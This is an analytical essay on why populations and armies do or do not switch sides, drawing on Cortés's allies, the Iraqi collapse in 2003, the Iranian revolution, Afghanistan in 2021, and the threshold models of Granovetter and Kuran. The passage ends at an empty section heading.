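When Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, the Aztec Empire dominated the region from its capital, Tenochtitlan. The empire surrounded Tlaxcala, a confederation of towns, but had never conquered it. The two had been at war for decades, and an Aztec blockade kept the Tlaxcalans short of salt and cotton.

Tlaxcala was already an enemy of the Aztecs when it joined Cortés, so it did not switch sides. The Totonacs of Cempoala, near the coast, are a better example of switching. They paid tribute to the Aztec ruler Moctezuma until that summer, when Cortés urged them to stop. They did, and they gave Cortés porters and warriors for his march inland.

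The Cempoalans also told Cortés that the Tlaxcalans would befriend him because they hated Moctezuma. He sent Cempoalan envoys ahead to propose friendship, but in early September the Tlaxcalans attacked him. They had some reason to, since he could easily have been an Aztec ally. He was travelling with people who had been Aztec subjects until a few weeks earlier, and he had been exchanging gifts with Moctezuma's ambassadors.

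The fighting lasted about two weeks. The Tlaxcalans had far more men, but they couldn't break the Spanish formation, with its horses, steel weapons and guns. After heavy losses, they made peace. The fighting had convinced them, as no envoy could, that this small force could survive against an army like their own. They also stood to gain an end to the blockade and a chance to defeat the Aztecs. Within weeks their warriors were helping the Spaniards massacre people in Cholula, a neighbouring city on the Aztec side. The Cempoalans had been right about Tlaxcala's interests, but their forecast would have looked badly wrong to anyone scoring it in the first week of September.

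The alliance nearly ended the following summer. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan, killing hundreds of Spaniards and many more Tlaxcalans, and the survivors retreated to Tlaxcala. Aztec envoys then offered the Tlaxcalans peace. Xicotencatl the Younger, who had commanded the army against Cortés in 1519, wanted to accept, but other Tlaxcalan leaders overruled him. Their reasons are hard to know, since Cortés had never looked weaker, but they probably expected the Aztecs to take revenge once the Spaniards had gone.

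Cortés also gained Texcoco, one of the three cities that jointly ruled the empire. One of Texcoco's princes, Ixtlilxochitl, had lost a dispute over the throne to a candidate Moctezuma supported. Ixtlilxochitl sided with Cortés, and the city became a base for the siege that destroyed Tenochtitlan in 1521. As in the Italian cities, a faction that had lost at home saw the outsider as a way back to power.

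Most accounts of these events come from people who were serving their own interests. Cortés wrote to his king to justify an expedition he had led without proper authority, and the Tlaxcalans later petitioned the Spanish crown for privileges, citing their loyalty. Both had reason to make the alliance look firmer than it was, so the reports of Xicotencatl's opposition are probably among the more reliable details.

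### The Iraqi army, 2003

When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, its leaders expected Iraqi units to surrender in large numbers. They also expected the public to welcome the invading troops, as some Iraqi exiles had predicted, and at least part of the government to keep working. Commanders planned to use the surrendered units, along with the Iraqi police, to keep order and guard the borders. The plan required soldiers to stop serving Saddam Hussein, stay together under their officers, and work for the invaders.

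They managed only the first of these. Iraq had more than 350,000 troops, and the invaders took about 7,000 of them prisoner, or 2 percent. Between 4,350 and 6,050 Iraqi soldiers died. Nearly all the rest went home, and no organised unit remained intact when major combat ended. *Why Was the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion So Weak?* (Hosmer, 2007) summarises Hosmer's RAND study of the collapse, which draws on interviews with former senior Iraqi officials. The total of 350,000 may overstate how many soldiers were actually serving, since desertion or poor recruitment had left some units at 40 percent or less of their authorised strength even before the war.

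RAND attributes the Iraqi army's collapse in 2003 mainly to poor morale. Pay and food were bad, and officers mistreated conscripts. Almost everyone thought the war was lost before it began, and few saw any reason to die for Saddam. The same had been broadly true for years without the army dissolving, but in 2003 soldiers stopped believing anyone would be left to punish them.

Colonel A. T. Said's account of his 150-man Republican Guard unit shows how this worked. On 19 March the unit deployed to guard a bridge north of Baghdad. That same day the security officer, whose job was to ensure the others' loyalty, became the first to desert. After that, groups of five or six left each day, and more once heavy bombing began. Said told those leaving not to worry and that he would join them soon. By 5 April no one in the unit had fired a shot, and only five soldiers remained. They took off their uniforms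 and went home with Said.

Elsewhere officers took part more openly. Colonel Abdul Kareem Abdul Razzaq, whose unit was fighting near Baghdad's airport, asked his remaining 600 men what they wanted to do, and they chose almost unanimously to leave. Another commander set out from Mosul for Baghdad with 7,800 troops and arrived with 50. RAND found that interviews with ordinary soldiers and events on the battlefield supported these officers' accounts, although the officers had an interest in blaming American air power and Saddam's folly rather than themselves.

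The Americans also had Arabic speakers call senior officials on their private numbers and ask them to turn against Saddam. The callers were so fluent that the officials took the calls for a loyalty test by Iraqi security and refused. A private could desert without trusting anybody, but a discontented general had no safe way to find out whether the offer was genuine.

The air force dropped about 50 million leaflets before and during the invasion. Some urged Iraqis to surrender, and others told them to abandon their weapons and return to their families. Very few surrendered and huge numbers went home, but RAND doubts that the wording of the leaflets had much to do with this, because soldiers said the air strikes and the approach of American ground forces made them leave.

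More than 85,000 Iraqis became prisoners in the 1991 Gulf War, which may have encouraged planners to expect surrenders in 2003. But about 40 percent of the estimated 400,000 Iraqi troops in the theatre, or 160,000 men, had deserted before the ground war started, so even in 1991 more Iraqi soldiers went home than surrendered. Going home was probably easier in 2003, because the army was fighting inside Iraq rather than occupying Kuwait.

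American commanders also made the opposite mistake. They expected the Republican Guard, the regime's better-paid and better-equipped force, to fight hard, but most of it vanished as well. Those who did fight were mostly militiamen from the Fedayeen Saddam and the ruling Ba'ath Party, along with foreign volunteers. The Fedayeen had spent years arresting and killing the regime's opponents, so they had reason to fear the regime's fall. Many militiamen deserted too once their own commanders disappeared.

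The error about surrendering units mattered because the invasion force was small. It numbered about 145,000, less than half of what an earlier plan had specified. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, had told Congress it was hard to imagine needing more troops to stabilise Iraq than to conquer it. Without Iraqi units to help, the Americans couldn't stop the looting or guard the arms depots. Many of the soldiers and officials who had gone home had the skills to join an insurgency, and some later did.

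We can't fully know whether Iraqi soldiers would have worked for the invaders, because the occupation authority formally disbanded the army in May. One special forces instructor said that he and his colleagues had all assumed they would return to their posts and help stabilise the country. Jay Garner, who first ran the occupation, called the decision a mistake. Walter Slocombe, an official in the occupation authority, replied that looters had stripped the bases, so a recall would have produced half a million men who needed food and shelter. Garner and Slocombe may both be right. The planners had counted on having disciplined units immediately, and by mid-April there weren't any.

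### Iran, 1978

In August 1978 the CIA completed a secret paper called "Iran After the Shah". Gooya News' *گزارش محرمانه سیا؛ همه‌چیز قرار بود طور دیگری پیش برود* (2026), an article in Persian, reports that the CIA paper's preface said Iran was not in a revolutionary or even pre-revolutionary situation. Five months later Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi left the country, and his monarchy fell in February 1979.

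The paper is usually judged slightly too harshly. It was about the succession if the Shah died, and the analysts stated at the outset that they were assuming a fairly smooth transfer of power. They then worked out who would support Queen Farah as regent until the crown prince came of age. But the sentence about revolution was a judgement about the present, and it was wrong. The analysts knew that Iranians were discontented, but they relied on the army's loyalty to the throne and thought the opposition could complicate a succession, not decide it.

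Other forecasts were similar. Major Don Adamick of US defence intelligence wrote that month that the government would probably be able to handle the unrest. He did notice that it was difficult for the Shah to keep liberalising and maintain order without cracking down too harshly. In a later report, described in MuckRock's *Declassified CIA memo shows how long it took*, the CIA doubted that either Ayatollah Khomeini's clerical followers or the secular National Front could take or hold power.

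*Policy Perception and Misperception* recounts that President Jimmy Carter wrote to his senior advisers on 11 November to complain about the quality of the intelligence. The CIA then brought in the political scientist Robert Jervis to help find out what had gone wrong. The resulting post-mortem, *Analysis of NFAC's Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (June 1979), covers the agency's analytical branch from mid-1977 to early November 1978. It concludes that by the summer of 1978 scattered information already showed that the Shah was in serious trouble, but that analysts didn't recognise this and gave no warning.

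The version published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has a section on the Shah's willingness to use force. Jervis thought this was the part the analysts had got most wrong. They believed the Shah would crack down if the protests became truly dangerous, so when he held back, they inferred that the protests weren't that dangerous yet. On this reasoning, every week of restraint looked like evidence that he was in control, and only his fall could have shown otherwise. The same restraint might have worried them if they had written down in advance what they would expect to see if he had lost the will to use force.

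Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, argues that the CIA made real errors before the Iranian revolution, but that correcting them would have made its judgement less certain without reversing it. He rejects the idea that competent analysts would have foreseen the revolution. Rulers with large, loyal armies usually survive protests, and many intelligence failures involve exceptions to sound generalisations like this one. Jervis also says the evidence doesn't support the common explanation that the CIA missed the revolution because it got most of its information from SAVAK, the Shah's secret police.

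How confident a forecast is still matters. Suppose one analyst had given the Shah a 5 percent chance of falling within a year, and another, with the same information but more doubt, had given him 25 percent. After he fell, their Brier scores would have been 0.90 and 0.56. Both are poor, but the second forecast might have led someone in Washington to prepare for his fall. Jervis doubts that it would have helped much, because the US government was deeply divided and had little power over events inside Iran.

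Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021), in *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution*, used computational methods to measure the volume and tone of American diplomatic cables, including those between Washington and its posts in Iran. They found that officials reported the unrest all along but were slow to stress its severity. This fits Jervis's account, in which the main problem was how people interpreted the facts they had.

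The army on which everyone had relied stopped serving the monarchy in February 1979. Air force technicians in Tehran joined the revolutionaries and fought the Shah's Imperial Guard. The army's commanders then declared it neutral, but did not put it at Khomeini's disposal. The declaration was closer to exit than to switching, but it was enough to bring the government down.

American officials underestimated the Iranian revolution and then the government it produced. For months afterwards, according to the National Security Archive, they tended to believe that Washington could either come to terms with the new regime or wait for its early collapse. The same government was still in power when Mossad forecast its fall in 2026. Forecasters have therefore both underestimated and overestimated the chance that an Iranian government would fall.

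### Afghanistan, 2021

President Joe Biden announced in April 2021 that American troops would leave Afghanistan, where they had supported the government against the Taliban for almost twenty years. In June the Wall Street Journal reported an intelligence assessment that the government could collapse as soon as six months after the withdrawal. On 8 July Biden said it was highly unlikely that the Taliban would overrun the whole country. On 11 August, with provincial capitals falling daily, Reuters quoted an American official who said the Taliban could isolate Kabul within 30 days and possibly take it within 90. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, before the withdrawal was complete.

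The estimate of "as soon as six months" was wrong because the government fell before that earliest date. "Within 90 days" was strictly correct, since the government fell four days later, but it was a poor basis for planning an evacuation because people who hear 90 days will assume they have at least several weeks. A forecaster who gave separate probabilities for collapse within one week, one month and three months would have had to say how likely an immediate collapse was.

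Much of the collapse happened through negotiation. The Washington Post reported that local deals began in villages in early 2020, after the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban to withdraw. Taliban commanders offered money or safety to soldiers who would hand over their weapons, though government officials described some of the deals as ceasefires. Village elders often carried these offers to surrounded outposts, where the soldiers might be short of food and ammunition and have no prospect of help. As the Americans left, the deals spread to districts and then to provincial capitals. The governor of Ghazni surrendered the city in return for safe passage, and government forces arrested him on the road to Kabul.

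Most of the men who accepted such terms went home, and others fled across the border. Relatively few joined the Taliban, who didn't need them to. So many men left that the effect was the same as if they had switched sides, since each outpost that gave up left the next one more exposed. A soldier who saw his neighbours making terms also had less reason to hold out. Later sections discuss this threshold explanation of sudden collapse.

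Tens of thousands of Afghan soldiers had died fighting the Taliban in earlier years, so weak loyalty can't fully explain the army's collapse, although Biden blamed the soldiers for being unwilling to fight. Until 2021 they had American air strikes, and foreign contractors maintained the Afghan army's aircraft. In 2022 the US government's inspector general for Afghan reconstruction judged the withdrawal of troops and contractors to be the single most important cause of the collapse. The soldiers' past conduct was a poor guide because they had fought with support they no longer had. Analysts knew the support was ending but misjudged how early soldiers and governors would act on that knowledge. Many made deals with the Taliban while American troops were still in the country.

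### What the real switches had in common

Capua, Cempoala and Texcoco changed sides, and Tlaxcala made an alliance that decided a war. These four cases can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them, especially when they were chosen because the outsider succeeded. Jervis makes the same objection to studying only intelligence failures. To find out whether a condition matters, researchers also need to study places where the condition was present and nobody switched.

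One hypothesis is that switching requires someone who can decide for a whole group. Capua had a senate and Tlaxcala had ruling lords who could negotiate terms and carry them out. An Iraqi private who left couldn't bring his division over to the Americans. Organisation alone isn't enough, though. Afghan commanders and governors could often bring their men with them, but most bargained for a way out instead of switching sides.

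The groups that switched also expected a specific gain, usually at a neighbour's or rival's expense. Capua wanted territory, the Cempoalans wanted to stop paying tribute, and Ixtlilxochitl wanted power in Texcoco. By contrast, an ordinary Cuban who disliked Castro in 1961 had no particular reason to expect to gain from joining the brigade. If this hypothesis is right, planners should be able to name what each group would gain. They should then ask who would lose by it, since those people may stay with their present ruler, as Nola did.

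People are probably more likely to switch sides if the outsider has already won a battle nearby. Southern Italians had just seen Hannibal destroy a Roman army at Cannae, and the Tlaxcalans had failed to destroy Cortés themselves. In Cuba, by contrast, the brigade was struggling to survive within hours of landing. But Naples also knew about Cannae and stayed with Rome, while Cempoala joined Cortés before he had beaten any Aztec force. A victory may make switching safer for people who already have a reason to switch, but have little effect on others.

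Some of the outsiders' most useful partners, most clearly Tlaxcala, had never served the ruler. In 2003, Kurdish fighters from a part of northern Iraq that Saddam no longer controlled advanced against his divisions with American special forces and air support. A planner who counts such groups as evidence that a population is ready to defect will overestimate how many of the ruler's own subjects will switch sides.

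## Why discontent rarely becomes open defection, and sometimes does so all at once

Kurdish fighters could advance on Saddam Hussein's divisions in 2003 because they already lived outside his control. Most people who dislike their ruler live under his control, and whether they can safely oppose him depends on how many others do so at the same time. The police can arrest one protester in a square but not a hundred thousand. Work on this problem by the sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Timur Kuran helps explain how a country can put up with a hated government for decades and then bring it down in a week.

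### A society of ten

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the share of a group he would have to see join a riot before joining it himself. Someone with a threshold of zero will break a window alone, while someone with a threshold of 80 percent waits until that share of the group is rioting. The threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. It depends on fear of arrest as well as anger, so a timid radical might have the same threshold as a bold moderate.

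Kuran's 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, *Now Out of Never*, applies this to a society of ten people. Their thresholds, in percent, are

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100.

The person with a threshold of zero protests, so 10 percent of the society is in the street. Everyone else will join only if at least 20 percent are already there, so they stay at home.

Suppose the police beat up one woman's brother, and her threshold drops from 20 to 10. She joins the lone protester, bringing participation to 20 percent. The other person with a threshold of 20 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 30, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. The tenth, whose threshold is 100, stays at home.

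The average threshold has fallen only from 47 to 46, and nine of the ten people have the same threshold as before. A pollster who measured discontent in both versions of this society would find little difference. The government's opponents also cannot count on such a beating to start a revolution. If the remaining person with a threshold of 20 had needed 30 instead, the protest would have stopped at two people.

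Granovetter gives the general rule. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of people acting at time *t*, and *F*(*x*) the share whose thresholds are *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the first version of the ten-person society, *F*(0.1) is 0.1, so it stops there.

Granovetter's examples use crowds of 100. In one, the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is small, at most about six people riot. When it passes roughly 12.2, the number of rioters jumps to nearly 100, although the average threshold hasn't changed. Granovetter admits there is no obvious sociological reason why such a slight change should matter so much.

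Chance can have the same effect. Granovetter considers a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common and crowds of 100 form at random. He calculates that 37 percent of these crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14 percent will have one such person but nobody prepared to follow him. So about half the crowds will produce one rioter or none, while others from the same city may riot in large numbers. The city may therefore be quiet one day and riot a few days later simply because different people turned up.

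People also pay more attention to some of their neighbours than to others. Granovetter imagines a man with a threshold of 50 percent in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting. He would not join if he gave everyone equal weight. But he knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and a friend counts twice as much for him as a stranger. He therefore perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. This fits Koehler's finding that close contacts persuaded discontented Syrian soldiers to desert. It also makes forecasting harder, because a planner would need to know who is friends with whom.

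### Why the thresholds stay hidden

The thresholds in Hungary or Czechoslovakia would have been hard to measure in advance, even with a good survey, because people have reasons to lie. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) describes how people who come to dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition seems weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Because everyone does it, the opposition looks weaker than it is, which gives everyone another reason to stay quiet. This hides the danger from the government and from its enemies. Early in 1917, for example, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's great explosion.

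In Kuran's model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for his public position against the discomfort of professing something he doesn't believe. Let *x* be his private view, running from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's, and let *S* be the share of people he expects to support the opposition openly. He supports it himself when

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

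Here *F* is the personal reward for siding with the opposition, and *f* is the reward for siding with the government. Each grows as that side gains supporters. This *F* is unrelated to Granovetter's. *N* is the satisfaction of being true to oneself, which increases as a person's public position gets closer to his private one.

In one of Kuran's illustrations of hidden discontent, a fifth of the people want the opposition's full programme, but nobody supports it in public because joining a movement with no members brings so little reward. If people came to believe that more than 15 percent would support it, everyone would switch to the opposition.

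Kuran concludes that growing discontent can set the stage for a revolution but can't start one by itself. A change in how much support people expect the opposition to have, or in the rewards for joining it, can start one. He cites research on France between 1830 and 1960 in which the level of collective violence was unrelated to the degree of mass discontent. His conclusion is a little too strong for the ten-person society, where one woman's anger was enough to start a revolution because someone else was already protesting alone. It holds in the 1989 illustration, where nobody will go first, however angry they are.

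This suggests that planners often look for hunger, unemployment and falling approval when a loosening of repression may matter more. Kuran points out that the French and Iranian revolutions both followed popular measures. The Shah had given the press more freedom and opened some military trials to the public, and his hesitation to use force probably made him look weak. Such changes show people that opposition has become safer, and once some begin to speak, others discover how many share their views.

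An outsider can affect all of this, though not always as it intends. Foreign money can raise the rewards for joining the opposition, as Kuran notes, and foreign broadcasts might reveal how many people share a listener's views. Bombing may weaken the police, but it also keeps people indoors, where they can't see each other. If it also causes a rally effect, it moves their private views towards the government.

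### One person's decision

The same reasoning can be put as a sum for one person. Let *p* be the chance that the outsider wins and stays, *G* what this person gains by having joined it, and *L* the punishment if it loses or leaves. It makes sense for him to switch only if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*,

which is the same as requiring *p* to be greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose a clerk in an occupied town detests the regime. If he helps the invader and the invader wins and stays, he gets a job and a clear conscience, which he values at 20 points. Otherwise he goes to prison, which he values at minus 100. He thinks the invader has a 30 percent chance of winning and staying, so his expected gain is 0.3 × 20 = 6 and his expected loss is 0.7 × 100 = 70, and he does nothing. He would need to put the invader's chance above 83 percent for helping to be worth the risk. Doubling the gain to 40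 lowers that threshold only to 71 percent.

Wanting the regime to fall gives him almost no reason to act, because he will enjoy its fall whether or not he helps. If the fall is worth 1,000 points to him and his help raises the chance of it by one in 100,000, this benefit adds a hundredth of a point to the sum. Kuran leaves it out of his model for the same reason. Hatred of the regime counts mainly through the satisfaction of acting on it, which is part of *G*. The few people for whom that satisfaction is enormous have very low thresholds. Someone who puts it at 900 will act when the chance of success is just over 10 percent.

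The clerk's calculation changes when others act. Suppose half the town openly opposes the regime, so he now puts the invader's chances at 70 percent. The police can no longer punish everyone, so he lowers his estimate of the punishment he would face if the regime survives to 20. His expected gain of 14 now exceeds his expected loss of 6, so he joins, even though his opinion of the regime hasn't changed. Later, staying neutral becomes risky too. Kuran thinks that as the Iranian opposition grew in 1978, fear of retribution drove more and more government workers to strike.

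Deserting is an easier decision than changing sides, because a deserter only needs to get home without being caught, whether or not the outsider wins. This is probably one reason so many more Syrian and Iraqi soldiers left than changed sides.

The clerk will find *p* the hardest number to estimate, and he will look for evidence. In Bueno de Mesquita's (2017) model, a population watches insurgents attack the government and then decides whether to rise. The attacks matter only for the information they give people, and a citizen mobilises only if success looks likely enough. An invader's early victories, such as Hannibal's at Cannae, may work similarly.

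### Control before collaboration

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that if people wait for good odds, they will mostly help whichever side already holds their town. An armed group that controls a place can protect those who help it and find those who betray it, so residents tend to collaborate with it even if they would have preferred its enemy. Where the army patrols by day and the rebels come at night, people try to satisfy both or avoid both.

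Kalyvas tested part of his theory on villages in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the German occupation and the civil conflict that accompanied it. Armed groups need informers to tell them whom to kill, and informers risk revenge in villages that neither side dominates. He therefore expected few targeted killings in those villages, and that was broadly what he found. If hatred drove such killings, we might expect the most where the two sides were evenly matched.

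Populations come over after an outside force has taken control, so planners are wrong to expect them to deliver control of the country. At the Bay of Pigs, planners expected Cubans to join a brigade that held only a strip of coast and some swamp. Russia got more obedience in Kherson, which its troops held.

But armies don't take control of places at random. Rebels may establish themselves first in villages where people already like them, which makes it hard to tell how much of the later collaboration is due to control. Tlaxcala also joined Cortés before he controlled any of central Mexico, though it had its own army. Kalyvas's argument applies best to unarmed people who can't leave.

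Preference falsification also gives an occupier reason to doubt its own popularity, because people who hid their dislike of the old rulers can hide their dislike of the new ones. Kuran uses this to explain why revolutionary governments persecute people who took part in the revolution. Many Iranians who had marched against the Shah had a great deal to lose from clerical rule, and Khomeini's government had good reason to suspect that they would march against it too if they dared.

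### Iraq in 1991

The clerk has to judge both whether the outsider will win and whether it will stay. Many Iraqis learned in 1991 that an outsider can win without staying. On 15 February, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush called on Iraq's army and people to "take matters into their own hands" and force Saddam Hussein to step aside. Just after the ceasefire two weeks later, soldiers retreating from Kuwait and civilians rebelled in Basra. The revolt spread through the mainly Shia south, and then the Kurds rebelled in the north. The government briefly lost control of most of the country's provinces.

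American troops were still in southern Iraq, but they didn't intervene. The ceasefire terms let the Iraqi army fly helicopters, which it used against the rebels. By early April the Republican Guard had retaken the cities. Tens of thousands of people died, and more than a million Kurds fled towards Turkey and Iran.

Anyone who forecast that Iraqis would rise was right, but the rebels made a serious mistake if they were counting on American help. Bush hadn't explicitly promised any, and his administration had hoped for a coup by officers rather than a popular revolt that might break up the country. Suppose a man in Basra thought the rebels had an 80 percent chance with American support and 5 percent without it. Joining may have looked sensible if he was certain of the support. If he had put the chance of support at 25 percent, he would have estimated the rebels' overall chance at 0.25 × 0.8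 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 24 percent.

Such promises are hard to believe because the outsider's interests change once people have acted on them. Encouraging a revolt takes only a few broadcasts, but soldiers may die protecting it afterwards. By then the revolt may already have tied down the enemy's army, which was all the outsider wanted. The people being encouraged can work this out, so they will trust troops who have settled in more than a speech.

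In April 1991 allied forces moved into the far north to protect the Kurds, and air patrols continued for years. This gave Kurdish fighters a territory of their own, from which they joined the Americans in 2003. The Shia south got air patrols in 1992 but no protection on the ground. Many people there were slow to show support when the Americans returned in 2003, and observers commonly attribute this to what had happened in 1991. If so, planners who expected a quick welcome had overlooked how their own country's past conduct affected *p*.

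### The men who do the punishing

Everyone deciding whether to defect openly considers the likely punishment, which soldiers and police would have to carry out. If soldiers and police refuse, the expected punishment becomes much smaller for the whole population at once. For this reason, Kuran gives people different weights in his model, so that a lieutenant in the capital counts for far more than a peasant in a remote village.

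Open defection came suddenly in Petrograd, the Russian capital, in 1917. On 23 February, by the calendar then in use, rumours of a food shortage had filled the streets with queues. A large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for something to do, and women were leaving their factories to march for Women's Day. The city had seen strikes before, but now the regiments that normally guarded the Tsar were at the front, and most of their replacements were poorly trained new recruits, closer in mood to the civilians. When officers sent them to control the crowds, the regiments fell apart. The British ambassador had reported some disorder but "nothing serious" three days before the dynasty fell.

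Like everyone else, a discontented soldier has a threshold for how many others must defect before he will. It is often high, because his superiors may shoot him if he refuses an order alone but can do little if his whole regiment refuses. He also has to guess what units across the city will do, usually without being able to ask them.

A soldier obeys partly because of the men beside him. In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht* (1948), Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz used interviews with prisoners, among other evidence, to study the German army of the Second World War. They concluded that most soldiers kept fighting more out of attachment to their own small unit than belief in Nazism. But the same attachment can lead a whole unit to leave the army together, as when Ali Mohsen's men followed him in Yemen. Pay also helps keep a soldier obedient, but it matters little once he doubts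 that his paymaster will be there next month.

A soldier who has fired on demonstrators may be even less likely to defect, because he can expect a trial, or worse, if they win. A ruler therefore has an incentive to involve as many units as possible in the shooting. Even soldiers who have done nothing wrong may fear a change of government. The political scientist Eva Bellin argued in *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2004) that armies built on ties of family, tribe or sect resist reform more stubbornly than professional ones, because their officers expect reform to ruin them, while professional officers can imagine a career under the next government.

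Threats from outside can strengthen these last two bonds. If an invader announces that it will purge the army and try its commanders, the people whose defection it needs have more to lose from defeat. An amnesty might do the opposite, but only if those people believe it, and it is another promise about what the outsider will do after it has won. Khomeini took this problem seriously, and told his followers to attack the army "in its heart", not its breast, and to keep appealing to the soldiers even if they opened fire.

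### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

The obvious objection to threshold models is that nobody sees the thresholds until it is too late to make a forecast. If nine people out of ten revolt, a theorist can say that there was no gap in the thresholds, and if only one does, that there was. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, observes that models of this kind became one of the most popular explanations of the Arab uprisings of 2011. The same models can account equally well for an identical triggering event that leads to no uprising, so they are not much use for predicting which will happen.

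Interviews after a successful revolution don't solve this, because people then have good reason to claim they opposed the old regime years earlier than they did. Kuran therefore expects researchers to overestimate how ready the country was for revolution. Their readers may then conclude that the experts missed obvious signs.

Granovetter says his theory would be of little interest if most people had thresholds of either 0 or 100 percent, meaning that they act, or don't, regardless of others, as people mostly do when they open umbrellas in the rain. He also describes David Dozier's 1977 attempt to predict behaviour from thresholds, using records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated how women's characteristics were related to their thresholds in 18 of the villages, then predicted the outcome in the other five.

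His method did worse than ordinary statistics when those characteristics explained less than half the variation in thresholds. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many predictions came close to 100 percent accuracy. But Granovetter warns that some of the characteristics could not have been measured beforehand and were closely tied to the thresholds themselves. The study therefore shows that thresholds can predict an outcome if one knows them well enough, but not that a planner could learn them in time, especially in a country where honest answers are dangerous.

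An experiment in Hong Kong found the opposite of what threshold models predict. Before a pro-democracy march in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some university students how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Their paper, *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), reports that students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go. These students seem to have reasoned that they weren't needed. The march was legal and fairly safe, so they had less need for the protection of a crowd. Threshold models may predict behavior better where the police shoot protesters, but that is a guess, and the same experiment would be hard to run there.

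Other researchers have looked for a tipping point that holds everywhere. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Pollock discusses a well-known experiment in which a committed minority consistently overturned a group's convention once it made up about 25 percent of the group. Campaigners have inferred that a quarter of the population can change a society, and Pollock says this inference made the experiment controversial. The participants were coordinating on a convention and had no secret police to fear. The ten-person society also shows why no single percentage could work for every country, since its tipping point depends on where the gaps are.

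Real crowds may depend less on any one person's threshold than these examples suggest. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the group's behaviour more predictable. In Granovetter's example, a crowd of 100 with thresholds running from 0 to 99 riots in full, but replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 stops the riot at one person. If people sometimes join slightly before their thresholds are met, however, somebody will soon join the first rioter, and the riot will continue. A forecaster then needs to know roughly how the thresholds are distributed, which is more feasible than knowing each one.

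*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) uses computer simulation to study what makes cascades more or less likely in artificial populations that follow Kuran's rules. To run the theory on a computer, the researchers had to make it more precise than Kuran had. Simulations like this can show whether his assumptions produce long periods of calm and rare collapses, but not whether Iranians or Cubans fit those assumptions.

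Kuran doesn't claim to predict when revolutions will happen. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), he argues that they will keep surprising people because preference falsification will keep hiding the relevant facts. His 1989 paper offers a measure of "revolutionary potential", which is higher when a revolution would be large and a small rise in the opposition's expected support would set it off. But calculating it requires knowing people's private views, so it is mainly useful for thinking clearly about what one doesn't know.

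He is more hopeful about the general process. *The Soviet Union’s flag came down for the last time today 1991*, in Utopia, You Are Standing in It, summarises his 1991 article as saying that successful protests in one East European country encouraged people in the next, that small concessions led protesters to demand more, and that each revolution took less time than the one before. After watching Czechoslovakia's neighbours, a forecaster in November 1989 should have considered its government much more likely to fall, though she couldn't have said in which week.

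The sociologist Randall Collins thought theory could do better than this. In the 1980s he argued that the Soviet Union was overextended and would lose its empire, and he later cited this as evidence that sociologists can predict large political changes. But he had expected the decline to take decades. His success is compatible with Kuran's pessimism, because a forecaster can know that a government is weakening without knowing when its subjects will find out.

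The theory gives forecasters reason to avoid extreme probabilities. If small and invisible differences decide the outcome, a forecaster can rarely justify a 90 percent chance that a population will rise next month, however much it hates its government, and she can't justify zero either. Most discontented populations stay quiet in most months, so she should start with a low probability and raise it when soldiers refuse orders, when a neighbouring government falls, or when people who used to complain only in private start complaining in public. Those public complaints may begin only days before an uprising.

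## Who tells planners that a population is ready to switch

People hide their views of a dangerous government, so a planner abroad usually has to rely on someone who claims to know those views. This may be an exile, a paid agent reporting from inside the country, or an official who passes on what exiles and agents have told him. Each may gain if the planner believes an uprising is likely.

### Machiavelli's warning

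In his *Discourses* on the Roman historian Livy, written about five hundred years ago, the Florentine writer Niccolò Machiavelli gives two reasons for distrusting exiles. They appear in book II, chapter 31, titled *Of the danger of trusting banished men* in the Standard Ebooks edition. The first is that an exile wants to go home and will abandon his foreign patron if he finds another way back. The second is that exiles give bad information. They long so much to return that they believe many untrue things, and they deliberately misrepresent other things.

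Machiavelli's main example is Alexander of Epirus, an uncle of Alexander the Great. In his telling, exiles from Lucania in southern Italy persuaded Alexander that he could conquer the whole country with their help. They later killed him because their fellow citizens had offered to let them come home if they did. His other example is Themistocles, the Athenian commander who fled to Persia, promised the king great things if he attacked Greece, and poisoned himself when he couldn't keep his promises.

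Neither story is very good evidence about forecasts. In Livy's version, the city of Taras invited Alexander to Italy, and the Lucanian exiles were followers he trusted, so the story is about loyalty. Machiavelli says the Persian king was Darius, who had died before Themistocles fled. Thucydides, who lived much closer to the events, says Themistocles died of illness and mentions poisoning only as something some people said.

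The reasoning is stronger than the examples. An interviewer may catch a liar in a contradiction, but an exile who sincerely believes his country is about to revolt will tell a consistent story. He may also have honest evidence for it, since most of the friends he phones at home share his politics.

### Walt on revolutions and war

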